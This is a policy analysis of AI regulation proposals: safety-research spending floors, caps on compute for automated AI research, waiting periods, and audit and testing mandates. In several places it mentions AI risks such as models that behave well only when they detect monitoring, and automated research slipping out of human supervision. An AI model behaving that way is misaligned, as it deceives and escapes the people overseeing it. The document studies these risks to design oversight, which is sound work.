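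OpenAI has released one of the few recent measurements, a 77% rise in documented safety and alignment workweeks between January and September 2026. OpenAI did the counting itself, and the growth rate alone doesn't show what share of research went to safety. If safety took up 10 of every 100 research workweeks in January and all other research doubled by September, safety's share would have fallen to 9% even with the 77% rise.

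A legislature choosing a percentage today would therefore not know whether it exceeded what companies already do. It could start with the reporting duty alone, require every company to use the same definition for a year, and then set the floor. Companies would have a reason to report low shares that year if they expected a floor slightly above current practice, but also a reason to report high ones, because customers and employees would see the figures.

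### Work that companies would do anyway

A required minimum adds nothing when a company meets it with work it would have done for profit. Five common kinds of safety work differ greatly in how much of the work companies would do for profit, and each includes some work that helps sell products and some that doesn't.

| Work | Commercial reason to do it | What a company might neglect |
|---|---|---|
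| Training models to follow instructions | Strong: customers pay for models that do what they ask | Whether a model still obeys in rare situations that customers never see |
| Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings | Weak: it sometimes helps engineers find faults | Signs that a model is hiding its aims or abilities |
| Security | Strong against theft of models and customer data | Containing the company's own models during tests |
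| Monitoring | Moderate: it catches fraud and embarrassing failures | Watching AI agents that work inside the company |
| Misuse filters | Moderate: they prevent scandals, but also turn away some paying customers | Rare and severe misuse, such as help with biological weapons |

Companies' commercial reasons for doing safety work can change. For example, after a company's agents have attacked an outside network, it may watch its internal agents closely to avoid lawsuits. A definition based on what was unprofitable in 2026 could be out of date by 2028. The drafter should therefore let the regulator revise the list at fixed intervals, with notice.

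The law could count any work whose main aim is to reduce serious harm, which would be more flexible than listing the activities that qualify. But a company's managers know a project's aim best, and they can write almost any project description to fit. A list is easier to audit, though it will miss new methods and include some work that has little to do with serious harm.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024) offer a more objective way to separate the two. They used standard tests to give each of many AI models a score for general capability, then checked how closely the models' results on safety tests followed that score. On many safety tests, more capable models did better, so a company could improve its results by building a more capable model, with no separate safety work. On other safety tests, results had little connection with capability, or more capable models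 did worse.

A regulator could use this method to decide which research areas to count, by crediting work that improves safety more than greater capability alone would. But the method applies only to research that affects a test score, so it can't classify security or early work on interpretability. The correlations also come from a particular set of models and may not hold for later ones.

### Four per cent or eighteen

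How safety work is defined can easily matter more than the percentage required. The next table uses invented figures for a laboratory with a $5 billion research budget and a 15% floor, which is $750 million. The narrow definition counts only interpretability and the monitoring of the company's own agents, while the broad one counts all five kinds of work.

| Work | Spending ($ million) | Share of budget | Counts under narrow definition | Counts under broad definition |
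|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 120 | 2.4% | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring of internal agents | 80 | 1.6% | Yes | Yes |
| Training to follow instructions | 350 | 7.0% | No | Yes |
| Security | 200 | 4.0% | No | Yes |
| Misuse filters | 150 | 3.0% | No | Yes |
| **Total that counts** | | | **4%** | **18%** |

Under the broad definition, the laboratory already spends $150 million more than the floor requires. It could cut that entire amount from interpretability and internal monitoring, the two kinds of work it has the least commercial reason to fund, and still comply.

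Under the narrow definition, the developer falls $550 million short of the 15% requirement. It could move that sum from other research, nearly quadrupling its spending on qualifying work. To keep all its other research, it would need about $647 million of new money, because the extra spending also raises the budget on which the 15% is calculated. It could also comply without doing any more safety work, by cutting its other research from $4.8 billion to about $1.1 billion.

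Raising the floor would do less than narrowing the definition. A 20% floor on the broad definition would require only $100 million more than the laboratory spends now. The legislature would have to set the floor at 29% to require the same $550 million of extra spending. Even then, the laboratory could spend all the extra money on training that makes its product more pleasant to use.

The law could compromise by giving partial credit. If it counted the first two kinds of work in full, half of spending on misuse filters, a quarter on security and a tenth on instruction training, the laboratory's safety share would be 7.2%. These weights work like the credits for cleaner fuels in California's fuel standard. But a fuel regulator can estimate emissions from physical measurements, while an AI regulator would have to guess how much of each kind of research companies would do anyway. Developers would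 contest every weight.

### A share of what?

The amount of safety work a mandate requires also depends on the denominator, even when everybody agrees on what counts as safety. In another invented example, a laboratory uses 1,000 units of compute this year, 600 to serve customers and 400 for research. Its safety research uses 30 units. Its research payroll is $1 billion, including $120 million for safety researchers. Three years ago it had 200 units of compute in total.

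| Denominator | Present share | Needed for a 15% floor | Change required |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 3% | 150 units | Five times as much |
| Research compute | 7.5% | 60 units | Twice as much |
| Research payroll | 12% | $150 million | A quarter more |
| Compute held three years ago | 15% | 30 units | None |

If the laboratory doubles its compute next year and keeps the same split, the first requirement rises to 300 units and the second to 120. The last stays at 30 units, which would then be 1.5% of its total compute.

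**All compute** is the hardest of these totals to shrink by relabelling, because the company doesn't have to separate its uses. But the duty would grow with the number of customers, so a company with a popular chatbot would have to do far more safety research than an equally advanced one that keeps its models to itself, although the second may be just as dangerous. The law would also have to specify who owns the compute when a developer's models run in another company's data centre. If the cloud provider's machines didn't count, a developer could reduce its duty by selling through that provider.

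**Research compute** tracks the activity the legislature wants to balance, but a company can shrink it by classifying experiments as product development. It can also leave out the compute used by the AI agents its researchers use every day, by treating them as ordinary office software. As those agents do more of the research, the denominator would cover a shrinking share of it unless the law expressly counted their compute.

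**Payroll** is well documented, since employers already report wages to the tax authorities. It suits fields where progress depends on people, and it would reward a company for hiring safety researchers or paying them better. Its weakness is that a company could hire 50 people for its safety team and give them no chips to run experiments on, which is roughly what Leike said had sometimes happened at OpenAI.

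**Compute held on a past date** is easy to verify and impossible to manipulate afterwards, and basing a share mandate on it gives a company certainty about what it owes. But the required amount stays fixed, so if compute grows quickly, the requirement becomes a small share of the company's current compute within a few years unless the law updates the date.

If the minimum is set as a share of research spending, a regulator can partly check a company's reported total against other records. American accounting rules require companies to disclose their research and development expense, and auditors check the accounts of listed companies. Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing in November 2026, so its accounts should become available for comparison. The federal research tax credit also gives companies a reason not to understate the total, because a smaller claim means a smaller credit.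 The accounting and tax definitions differ, and neither isolates AI research, but a company that reported $5 billion of research to investors and $2 billion to the safety regulator would have to explain the gap.

A threshold based on research spending can instead encourage developers to report less research. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, as Baker Botts describes it, covers developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. If a Californian floor of 15% used the same test, a developer with revenue below the threshold and a research budget of $1.05 billion could avoid $157.5 million of required safety research by reclassifying $50 million of its spending. The drafter could avoid this sudden jump in the requirement by applying the percentage only to research spending above the threshold.

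### The case for a floor

Supporters of a minimum share can argue that results are hard to measure. A legislature that can't set an enforceable limit on the chance of a catastrophe can still require companies to work on the problem, and part of the required research would go into better tests. The requirement could then be temporary, ending by the date when the legislature expects direct standards to replace it.

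The percentage is also hard to defend, because nobody can show that 15% is better than 5% or 33% without a way to measure how much safety the research produces. Supporters can answer that a rough number is still better than leaving the amount to companies that gain from a low one. This is persuasive if companies now do much less safety research than the public would want, but so far the evidence for that is mostly the judgement of experts such as Bengio and Hinton, without measurements to support it.

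Competition is one reason to think that companies do too little safety research. Suppose two rival laboratories could each shift a tenth of their research to safety. If only one does so, it loses $1 billion in sales to the other, but if both do, neither gains on the other. Each shift also lowers the chance of an accident that would damage the whole industry, and that reduction in risk is worth $400 million to each laboratory.

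| | Rival doesn't move | Rival moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory doesn't move** | 0 | +$1.4 billion |
| **Laboratory moves** | –$0.6 billion | +$0.8 billion |

The laboratory earns more by staying put, whatever its rival does. The same is true of the rival, so both stay put and gain nothing, although each would be $800 million better off if both moved. A floor that applied to both would make them both move. The floor would fail if a third laboratory outside California's reach could take the sales. Its value also depends on how much business a company loses by doing more safety work, since some of that work attracts customers.

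Anthropic's recent conduct suggests that competition doesn't rule out voluntary restraint. Amodei said that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This is the company's own account, and he gave it while asking for legislation that would slow his rivals too. A research floor would count the research done during the delay but not the cost of waiting, which may have been the largest expense.

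The third argument is that an inspector can check spending. Payroll records and cloud invoices show how much a company spent. An auditor can check what the money was spent on by taking a random sample of the experiments that the company labelled as safety research and reading their code and results. If 24 of 100 sampled experiments were not safety research, the auditor could be 95% confident that the true rate of mislabelling was between about 16 and 32%. (Large experiments should have a higher chance of selection, or the auditor will learn little about where the compute went.) The regulator could then reduce the company's claimed total by that proportion without having to dispute every project.

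To enforce a minimum research share, California would need people who can check a company's accounts. The verifiers under SB 813 and the auditors under AB 1405 assess AI systems and models, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Someone who is good at eliciting unsafe behavior from a model may not know how to trace a transfer between budgets. Becker's bill would have to extend one of those laws or pair AI specialists with financial auditors.

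### Three objections

The first objection to a minimum share is that developers could relabel other work as safety research, as Chinese firms relabelled other spending to reach a research threshold. AI developers can do this more easily than most companies because so much of their ordinary work resembles safety research. Auditing a sample of projects helps only when the auditor and the company agree on what counts. An auditor can check whether an experiment happened, but honest experts can disagree about whether an experiment on reducing a model's factual errors is safety research or product improvement. The regulator could reduce these disputes by publishing rulings on example projects before the duty begins, as tax authorities do.

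The second objection is that a minimum can lead generous companies to spend less, as it seems to have done with some large firms in India. Only companies already above the minimum could make such cuts. The laboratory with 18% under the broad definition could reduce its spending, but under the narrow definition it had 4% and would have to spend more. A demanding minimum with a narrow definition therefore carries less of this risk than an easy minimum with a broad one.

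It creates a problem of speed instead. If the laboratory's research budget stayed the same and its qualifying work grew by 40% a year, the share would take about four years to rise from 4% to 15%. If the budget also grew by 50% a year, the qualifying work would have to more than double every year to reach 15% in the same time. Companies forced to go faster would probably fund weak projects, since experienced safety researchers are scarce. A legislature could phase the floor in over several years, or let companies pay universities and nonprofits to do part of the work.

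The third objection is that safety research can make models more capable, so a floor might speed up the development it is supposed to balance. For example, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes training OpenAI's GPT-3 models on people's judgements of their answers. OpenAI presented the method as part of its alignment work. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method then helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted to use.

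The same experiment shows a problem with compute shares. The final stage of this training for the largest model took less than 2% of the compute that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. A company that used the method well would barely move towards a 15% compute floor, while one that ran a huge but uninformative experiment could meet it. Money or staff time would be a fairer measure for this kind of work, because much of the effort goes into collecting human judgements.

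A definition of safety research that excluded everything that improves a product would be too narrow. Instruction training, for example, can improve a product and also teach models to refuse some dangerous requests. If the law gave credit only to research with no commercial value, companies would have a reason to choose projects that nobody would ever apply to a real model. The drafter could count instruction training when it addresses dangers that customers don't pay to avoid, such as a model that behaves well when it detects monitoring and differently when it doesn't. A company could still profit from any improvement, but it would have to start with a problem that the market gives it little reason to solve.

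## Capping the compute used for automated AI research

The input cap in California's November report would limit the compute a developer uses for automated AI research, without restricting other uses. A requirement to devote a minimum share of resources to safety would let the developer use the rest as it likes, including for automated AI research.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes two ways in which automating AI research could cause harm. Dangerous abilities might arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare defences against threats such as an engineered virus. People might also supervise less of the research, and a model with harmful tendencies could end up in charge of designing more advanced ones. IFP finds these risks plausible but hard to evaluate on present evidence.

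### Quarterly reports and a power in reserve

Under California's proposal, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research, as Wiblin explains. The state could then cap that fraction if it judged the risk had become unacceptable. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the disclosure and the limit as separate recommendations, and the legislature could pass one without the other.

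Some supporters make the power sound stronger than it is. The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of reactions to the report, includes one from Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI, who was surprised to find California "BANNING RECURSIVE SELF-IMPROVEMENT" on page six. The power lets the state cap the fraction of compute used for automated AI research, and the state might never use it. Setting the cap at zero would be a ban, so a legislature that doesn't want to give an agency that option should write a lowest permissible cap into the law.

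"Unacceptable risk" is a vague trigger for a cap. A bill could instead name an event, such as a developer rating its own model as highly capable of AI self-improvement. *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI has already given its Astra 6.2 model a "High" rating of this kind. But a company that expected such a rating to trigger a cap would have a reason to rate its next model lower, so an outside body should do the rating.

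The bill would also have to name the agency that decides. One candidate is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which already receives related information. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, SB 53 requires large developers to send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers could send compute reports to the same office, but they would all have to use the same dates for the state to compare the reports.

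Enforcement would need to be much stronger than SB 53's. That law's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on compute and uses 25% of it for automated research under a 20% cap. A $1 million fine would be 0.2% of the $500 million spent above the cap. The November recommendations go further. Wiblin says companies would have to prove that they were following the state's rules, and a court could stop a company from developing models until it did.

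SB 53's revenue test could also leave a gap, because a laboratory that sold nothing could automate its research and stay below the $500 million threshold for a large developer. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on third-party auditing of frontier AI, endorses the report's proposal to treat a company as large if it invests enough in AI research, whatever its revenue.

### Where the freed compute goes

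In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. IFP considers "pace" too vague to act on and proposes a more specific meaning. The government would identify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that passed a threshold would get incentives to move resources into making more models and applications available to people, or into research that makes further automation safer, including work on society's defences.

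The two proposals differ most in what happens to the compute that a limit frees. Suppose a company uses 300 units of compute for automated research and has to cut back to 200. Under a simple cap, it can use the freed 100 for whatever is most profitable, including a larger training run for its next model. IFP would steer those units towards serving customers or safety work. But it proposes incentives rather than a legal limit like California's, and it leaves open which activities should count and whether the government should influence the allocation at all. Most of its 23 recommendations are preparatory steps, such as more transparency and better-funded federal expertise.

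IFP also gives five tests for any policy adopted soon. The policy should:

- target serious and irreversible harms;
- avoid slowing the spread of existing AI;
- be worth having even if the risks turn out to be small;
- not put cautious companies at a disadvantage;
- not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

Quarterly reporting does well on all five criteria because it restricts nothing and costs little. How well a cap does depends heavily on how it is drafted.

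### A fifth of a growing total

A cap on a share limits how a company divides its compute, but not how much it uses in total. Suppose a developer starts with 100 units of compute, which grows 2.5-fold each year, and always uses 40% for research and the rest for customers. The table shows how much automated research three caps would allow.

| Year | Total compute | 20% of all compute | 20% of research compute | Fixed cap of 20 units |
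|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 250 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 625 | 125 | 50 | 20 |
| 4 | 1,563 | 313 | 125 | 20 |

Under either share cap, the company can use almost 16 times as much compute for automated research in the fourth year as in the first. If better algorithms also halve the compute needed for a given experiment every year, the amount of research that a share cap allows grows fivefold a year (2.5 × 2), or 125-fold over the three years, and the amount that the fixed cap allows grows eightfold over the same period.

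To hold the amount of research steady under these assumptions, the state would have to divide the share by five every year, from 20% to 4%, then 0.8%, then 0.16%, or halve the fixed cap every year. Automated research also produces better algorithms, so the more it succeeds, the faster the cap loosens.

A cap on the share of all compute also allows a company to do more automated research as its sales grow. Under a 20% cap, a developer that uses 80 units of compute for other work may use 20 for automated research. If it adds another 80 units to serve customers, it may use 40. This rewards the spread of AI, which IFP wants, but serving more customers doesn't make automated research any safer.

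Capping automated AI research as a share of research compute removes this link to sales. The cap gives a company a reason to exaggerate its total research, whereas a minimum safety share gives it a reason to understate the total. If California passed both and defined research the same way in each, the two incentives would partly cancel out. For example, a company with 400 units of research compute would have to use at least 60 for safety under a 15% minimum, and could use up to 80 for automated research under a 20% cap. If it relabelled 100 units of product work as research, it could do 20 more units of automated research but would have to do 15 more units of safety research.

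Of the three, only the fixed cap directly limits the amount of compute used for automated research. It suits the danger better, because 20 units of compute spent on automated research can produce the same dangerous model whether the company has 100 units in total or 1,000. But it would be hard to set. A cap that allows useful work today could be far too loose in two years if algorithms improve quickly, and companies would lobby over every revision. The law would also have to count a company's affiliates together, as SB 53 does for revenue, or a developer could split in two and get two allowances.

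### Counting the jobs

A cap requires a legal definition of automated research, and people in the industry use the related terms loosely. The Governor of California's definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI) rules out human input. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that his company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", but he was describing researchers and models working together. A cap based on the governor's definition might not affect any company today, while one based on Brin's usage could cover much of the industry's research.

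Most of the difficulty in deciding what counts toward the cap comes from experiments. An AI agent might use one unit of compute to plan an experiment and write the code, then start a training run that uses 99. The job uses one unit of the allowance if only the agent's own computing counts, and 100 if the experiment counts too.

In the invented example below, a developer has 1,000 units of compute, 400 of them for research. Its agents use 20 units for their own reasoning and coding. The agents choose and launch experiments that use 100 units, and they code and launch experiments chosen by people that use another 180. People choose, code and launch the experiments that use the remaining 100.

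| What counts as automated research | Units | Share of all compute | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' own computing | 20 | 2% | 5% |
| The same, plus experiments that agents choose | 120 | 12% | 30% |
| The same, plus all other experiments that agents launch | 300 | 30% | 75% |

A 20% cap on all compute would make the company cut back only under the broadest definition, while a 20% cap on research compute would make it cut back under the two broadest. By writing the definition, the state would therefore be deciding whether the cap affected anybody, perhaps years before it chose a percentage.

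The measures that developers already publish don't show how much compute automated AI research uses. Anthropic's Claude models write more than 80% of the code that the company merges into its systems, but that figure doesn't measure compute, since a single line can fix a typo or start a month-long training run. OpenAI's figures for research acceleration include how often its agents complete tasks unaided and how much its researchers spend on coding agents. These are useful signs of automation, but neither measures the compute used in experiments that agents run. Companies would have to work that out from the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips, which typically record the account that started each job, the number of chips it used and how long it ran.

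Those logs make it easy to count every job that an agent's account starts, but a company could get around the rule by having an employee start the jobs instead. Counting jobs by who chose the experiment addresses more directly the danger that people stop directing the research, but it requires a judgement about each job.

Splitting mixed jobs by working time would let a company use up less of its allowance as its automation improved. If a person spends two hours on an experiment and an agent spends six, the job counts as 75% automated. If a better agent does the same work in an hour and a half, the figure falls to 43%.

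A workable rule might treat a job as automated unless the company can show that a person chose the experiment and approved its design. An inspector could sample some jobs and ask the named employees what each job tested and why. An employee who had approved 400 experiments in a day would struggle to answer. Record-keeping might be a nuisance for small jobs, so the rule could apply only above a certain size, with runs from the same experiment counted together.

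### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can estimate a company's total compute more easily than how the company divides it among uses. Chip purchases, cloud invoices and electricity bills give some idea of the total, but they don't show whether a given chip was used to serve customers or to train an experimental model.

Judging by IFP's recommendations, much technical work remains. IFP wants a consortium of government and industry to prototype ways of verifying what AI hardware is doing, set up hardware testbeds and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. California could start before these exist by placing evaluators inside the companies. Under the November recommendations, licensed evaluators would get full access to the staff and information they need, and the state would see their findings unredacted. AVERI thinks the evaluators' first priority should be monitoring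 steps towards recursive self-improvement.

Letting the company set the terms of access has already caused a problem. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors. That may justify withholding the evidence from the public, but not from a regulator that can protect trade secrets.

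According to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wants governments to receive reports on how much of the research loop companies have automated. Governments would learn more from such reports than from compute figures alone, because a company might use the same 200 units of compute in two successive quarters while its agents went from carrying out experiments to choosing them.

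### Whether the loop feeds itself

The case for a cap is strongest if automated research speeds itself up. Better models make research faster, which produces better models sooner. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so progress accelerates only if better models speed up research more than the added difficulty slows it down.

Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last did. If each generation takes 1.2 times as much work as the one before, the next will arrive in 9.6 months (12 × 1.2 ÷ 1.5) and the one after that in 7.7. If each takes 1.8 times as much work, the intervals lengthen to 14.4 and then 17.3 months, even though AI is doing a lot of the research.

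METR's assessment supports the view that AI now helps substantially with AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) adds that increased use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, the pace would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate without that increase.

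The uncertainty is wide, from roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. If the law allowed a cap once progress exceeded 1.2 times the earlier pace, every estimate in that range would satisfy it. If the threshold were double the earlier pace, the state and the company could spend months in court arguing over whether progress had passed it.

METR's figures also can't show whether the loop sustains itself. A single rise in speed fits both versions of the example above, and it takes several generations to tell them apart. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but an obstacle could still appear. IFP notes that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had found no recent speedup in its benchmarking as of August. Both findings could be right, because one company can speed up without changing the trend for the field.

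Forecasts of automated AI research vary. Wiblin cites evidence that full recursive self-improvement could become possible by the summer of 2027, while IFP reports a simple METR forecast in which AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical of the whole idea.

How much a compute cap would slow the loop depends on what limits the research. If agents have more good ideas than they can test, compute for experiments is the bottleneck, and a cap that covers experiments would slow progress. If good ideas are scarce, progress depends more on the agents' own reasoning, which may use so little compute that a 20% cap never restricts it. Nobody has published enough evidence to show which case describes the leading companies.

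A legislature could regulate the pace of AI progress directly. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure for pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. A limit on how fast the score could fall would be a performance standard on capability, and companies couldn't avoid it by relabelling computing jobs. But a base model is a model before later training, which can add dangerous skills without improving the base model's score. Mowshowitz also reports that the computer scientist Boaz Barak, whose plan for keeping AI under control needs a cap on the rate of progress, says he doesn't know a good way to set or implement one.

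### A waiting period instead

Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research on future models, so that people have time to study it first. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier for such research, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

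The next table shows how many generations of models a company could produce in a year if each model had to help with the research before its successor could appear.

| Development time per generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |

A 90-day wait has more effect as research speeds up, because it limits the company to about four model generations a year however fast it works. A share cap, by contrast, allows more research as algorithms improve. Inspectors could also check a date more easily than the purpose of thousands of computing jobs, although they would still need to know when a model first did research.

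The waiting period doesn't limit how large each improvement is, and the previous model can keep working on research in the meantime. Companies might also argue that a new model doesn't advance the frontier. A legislature could combine a waiting period with quarterly compute reports to avoid choosing a percentage. The agency's power to extend the wait would still need limits. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei's long discussion of making AI trustworthy never addresses how to make the officials who would control it trustworthy.

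### Rivals, safety work and honest companies

Opponents can argue that a California cap would send the research elsewhere. Wiblin replies that companies couldn't move all their researchers out of the state within months, and that the law could cover any company doing business there. He is probably right about the researchers, but computing is easier to move. Someone in San Francisco can run a program in a Texas data centre, so the cap would have to cover a company's computing wherever it takes place.

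A California cap couldn't cover a Chinese developer that does no business in the state. Amodei says that American companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a cap halved the pace of the Californian companies and Chinese companies kept theirs, a nine-month lead would last 18 months. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers depended on copying American models, since they would have less to copy. IFP wants the federal government to extend the lead through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which California can't do by itself. A longer lead would make a temporary slowdown less risky.

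A cap could also restrict safety research. In one project on an open safety problem, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, according to IFP. That is one project with only two people for comparison, but agents that good could do a lot of useful safety work. Exempting such work, as Anthropic does during its 14-day wait, again raises the problem of defining safety research.

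The exemption can also loosen the cap on other research. Suppose a company may use 200 units of compute for automated research, and its agents use 50 for safety research and 150 for other research. If the state exempts safety research, the company can raise its other research to 200 units, a third more than before, without doing any more safety research. The state could prevent this by lowering the cap to 150 units when it grants the exemption.

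A badly written cap could hurt careful companies most. A company that labels every doubtful job as automated will reach the limit before a rival that counts such jobs as exempt. A cap set as a share of a company's total compute could also penalize it for delaying a release. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at flagging misuse. A company that does this may serve fewer customers, which would reduce its total compute and therefore its allowance, while a rival that released its models early would get a larger one. A fixed cap or a waiting period avoids that penalty. To make labelling consistent, the state could have the same evaluators classify a sample of jobs at every company and publish their rulings.

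### Speech, borders and due process

Wiblin expects companies that sue over the new laws to rely on free speech, California's reach beyond its borders and due process.

American courts have held that the First Amendment can protect computer code, so a company might argue that limiting its research restricts its expression. California could answer that the cap limits how much computing the company uses, regardless of what the code expresses. The company could also challenge the reporting duty, because the Constitution restricts when a government can compel speech. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. A count of chip-hours is much more factual than those reports, so a duty to disclose it would be easier to defend than a duty to explain publicly how dangerous the company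 considered its own research.

California has some legal support for regulating beyond its borders. In 2023, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the state's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers raise most of the pigs in other states. But that law applies to sales in California, while a compute cap would apply to work in other states even if the resulting model never went on sale. The drafter could strengthen the cap's legal position by limiting it to companies that direct the research from California or sell their models there.

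The due process argument mainly concerns the emergency shutdown power, which would let the state act immediately. A cap is less urgent, so the state could publish its evidence, hear the company's objections and give it a few months to comply. A precise definition of automated research would also help, because a court may reject a rule too vague for companies to follow.

The federal government may join the opposition. The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. The order doesn't override those laws, and Wiblin notes that doing so would take an act of Congress, which he considers unlikely in the near future. The task force would therefore have to win in court. The legislature can limit the damage from a defeat by putting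 the cap and the reports in separate sections and stating that either section stays in force if a court strikes down the other.

### What Becerra left out

The cap may be dropped before any court reviews it. Becerra did not mention it when he welcomed the report, although Wiblin considers it the part he would least like to lose.

Becerra hasn't rejected the cap either. He called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and said he would "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to". Quarterly reports would supply some of that evidence. Passing the reporting requirement first would be a natural compromise, but a slow one. If an ordinary bill took effect in January 2028, the first full quarter of figures would end in March, well after the summer of 2027, which is the period Wiblin worries about.

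## Requiring a set amount of safety testing

A legislature can also require a set amount of testing, measured in days, trial runs, money or audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor. This duty is a volume mandate because it requires one audit a year, starting in 2028.

### One audit a year in Illinois

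The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally bill SB 315) requires a large frontier developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

Compliance means following the Act's rules on safety frameworks and model reports, which largely match SB 53's. The auditor checks whether the developer followed these rules and assesses the developer's internal controls. The Act sets no minimum for testing hours, test runs or spending, and the auditor doesn't have to test a model. A developer that commits to only two days of testing in its framework can get a clean audit by doing that much.

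*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the Illinois duty as a mandatory third-party evaluation of models. That overstates the duty, since the auditor examines the company's compliance and may never run the model. Even this duty is unusual. According to the comparison, New York's RAISE Act originally included a third-party requirement but lost it after fierce opposition, and California legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text.

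Illinois specifies the auditor's independence and access more exactly than the amount of work the auditor must do. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The audit report must describe the method and the information reviewed, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. The Act doesn't forbid a very thin audit, but outsiders could notice one from the published report.

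A yearly audit also fits poorly with the pace of releases. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November and GPT-5.5 the following April, so a yearly auditor could examine a model after its successor had replaced it. Requiring tests at each release would avoid the delay, but the law would then have to define a release. The Act requires a new transparency report for any "substantially modified" model and lets developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide which changes are substantial. A company facing a costly test at each release would have a reason to call its next model a minor update.

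### Twenty working days in Europe

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), comes closer to specifying an amount of testing. The Code is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, as the experts who chaired its drafting explain in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Besides planning duties, the Code has an appendix on the resources evaluators need.

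Evaluation teams should have enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix faults in them, run them and analyse the results. The Code gives the example of "at least 20 business days", which it calls appropriate for most risks and methods. Because this isn't a fixed minimum, a company could argue that a familiar test needs less time, and a regulator could argue that a new one needs more.

The Code requires "adequate" compute and staff but gives no figures for either. The compute has to be enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and the engineering budget has to cover finding software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. The Code does describe who is qualified, for example someone with a relevant doctorate or three years of work in the field.

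Developers that follow the Code must also bring in independent evaluators, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is similar to, and no riskier than, a model that has already passed a full assessment. The second applies if a company can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The second exception is more lenient than a volume mandate that becomes impossible to meet when evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies a reason not to search very hard.

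Outside testers have often had less than 20 working days. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, reports that METR evaluated GPT-5 over three weeks and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max over two, while SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, spent eight days on GPT-5.5. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) puts OpenAI's longest continuous period of outside access before a release at between two and three weeks. These periods exclude OpenAI's own testing, so they don't show that it spent too little time on testing overall.

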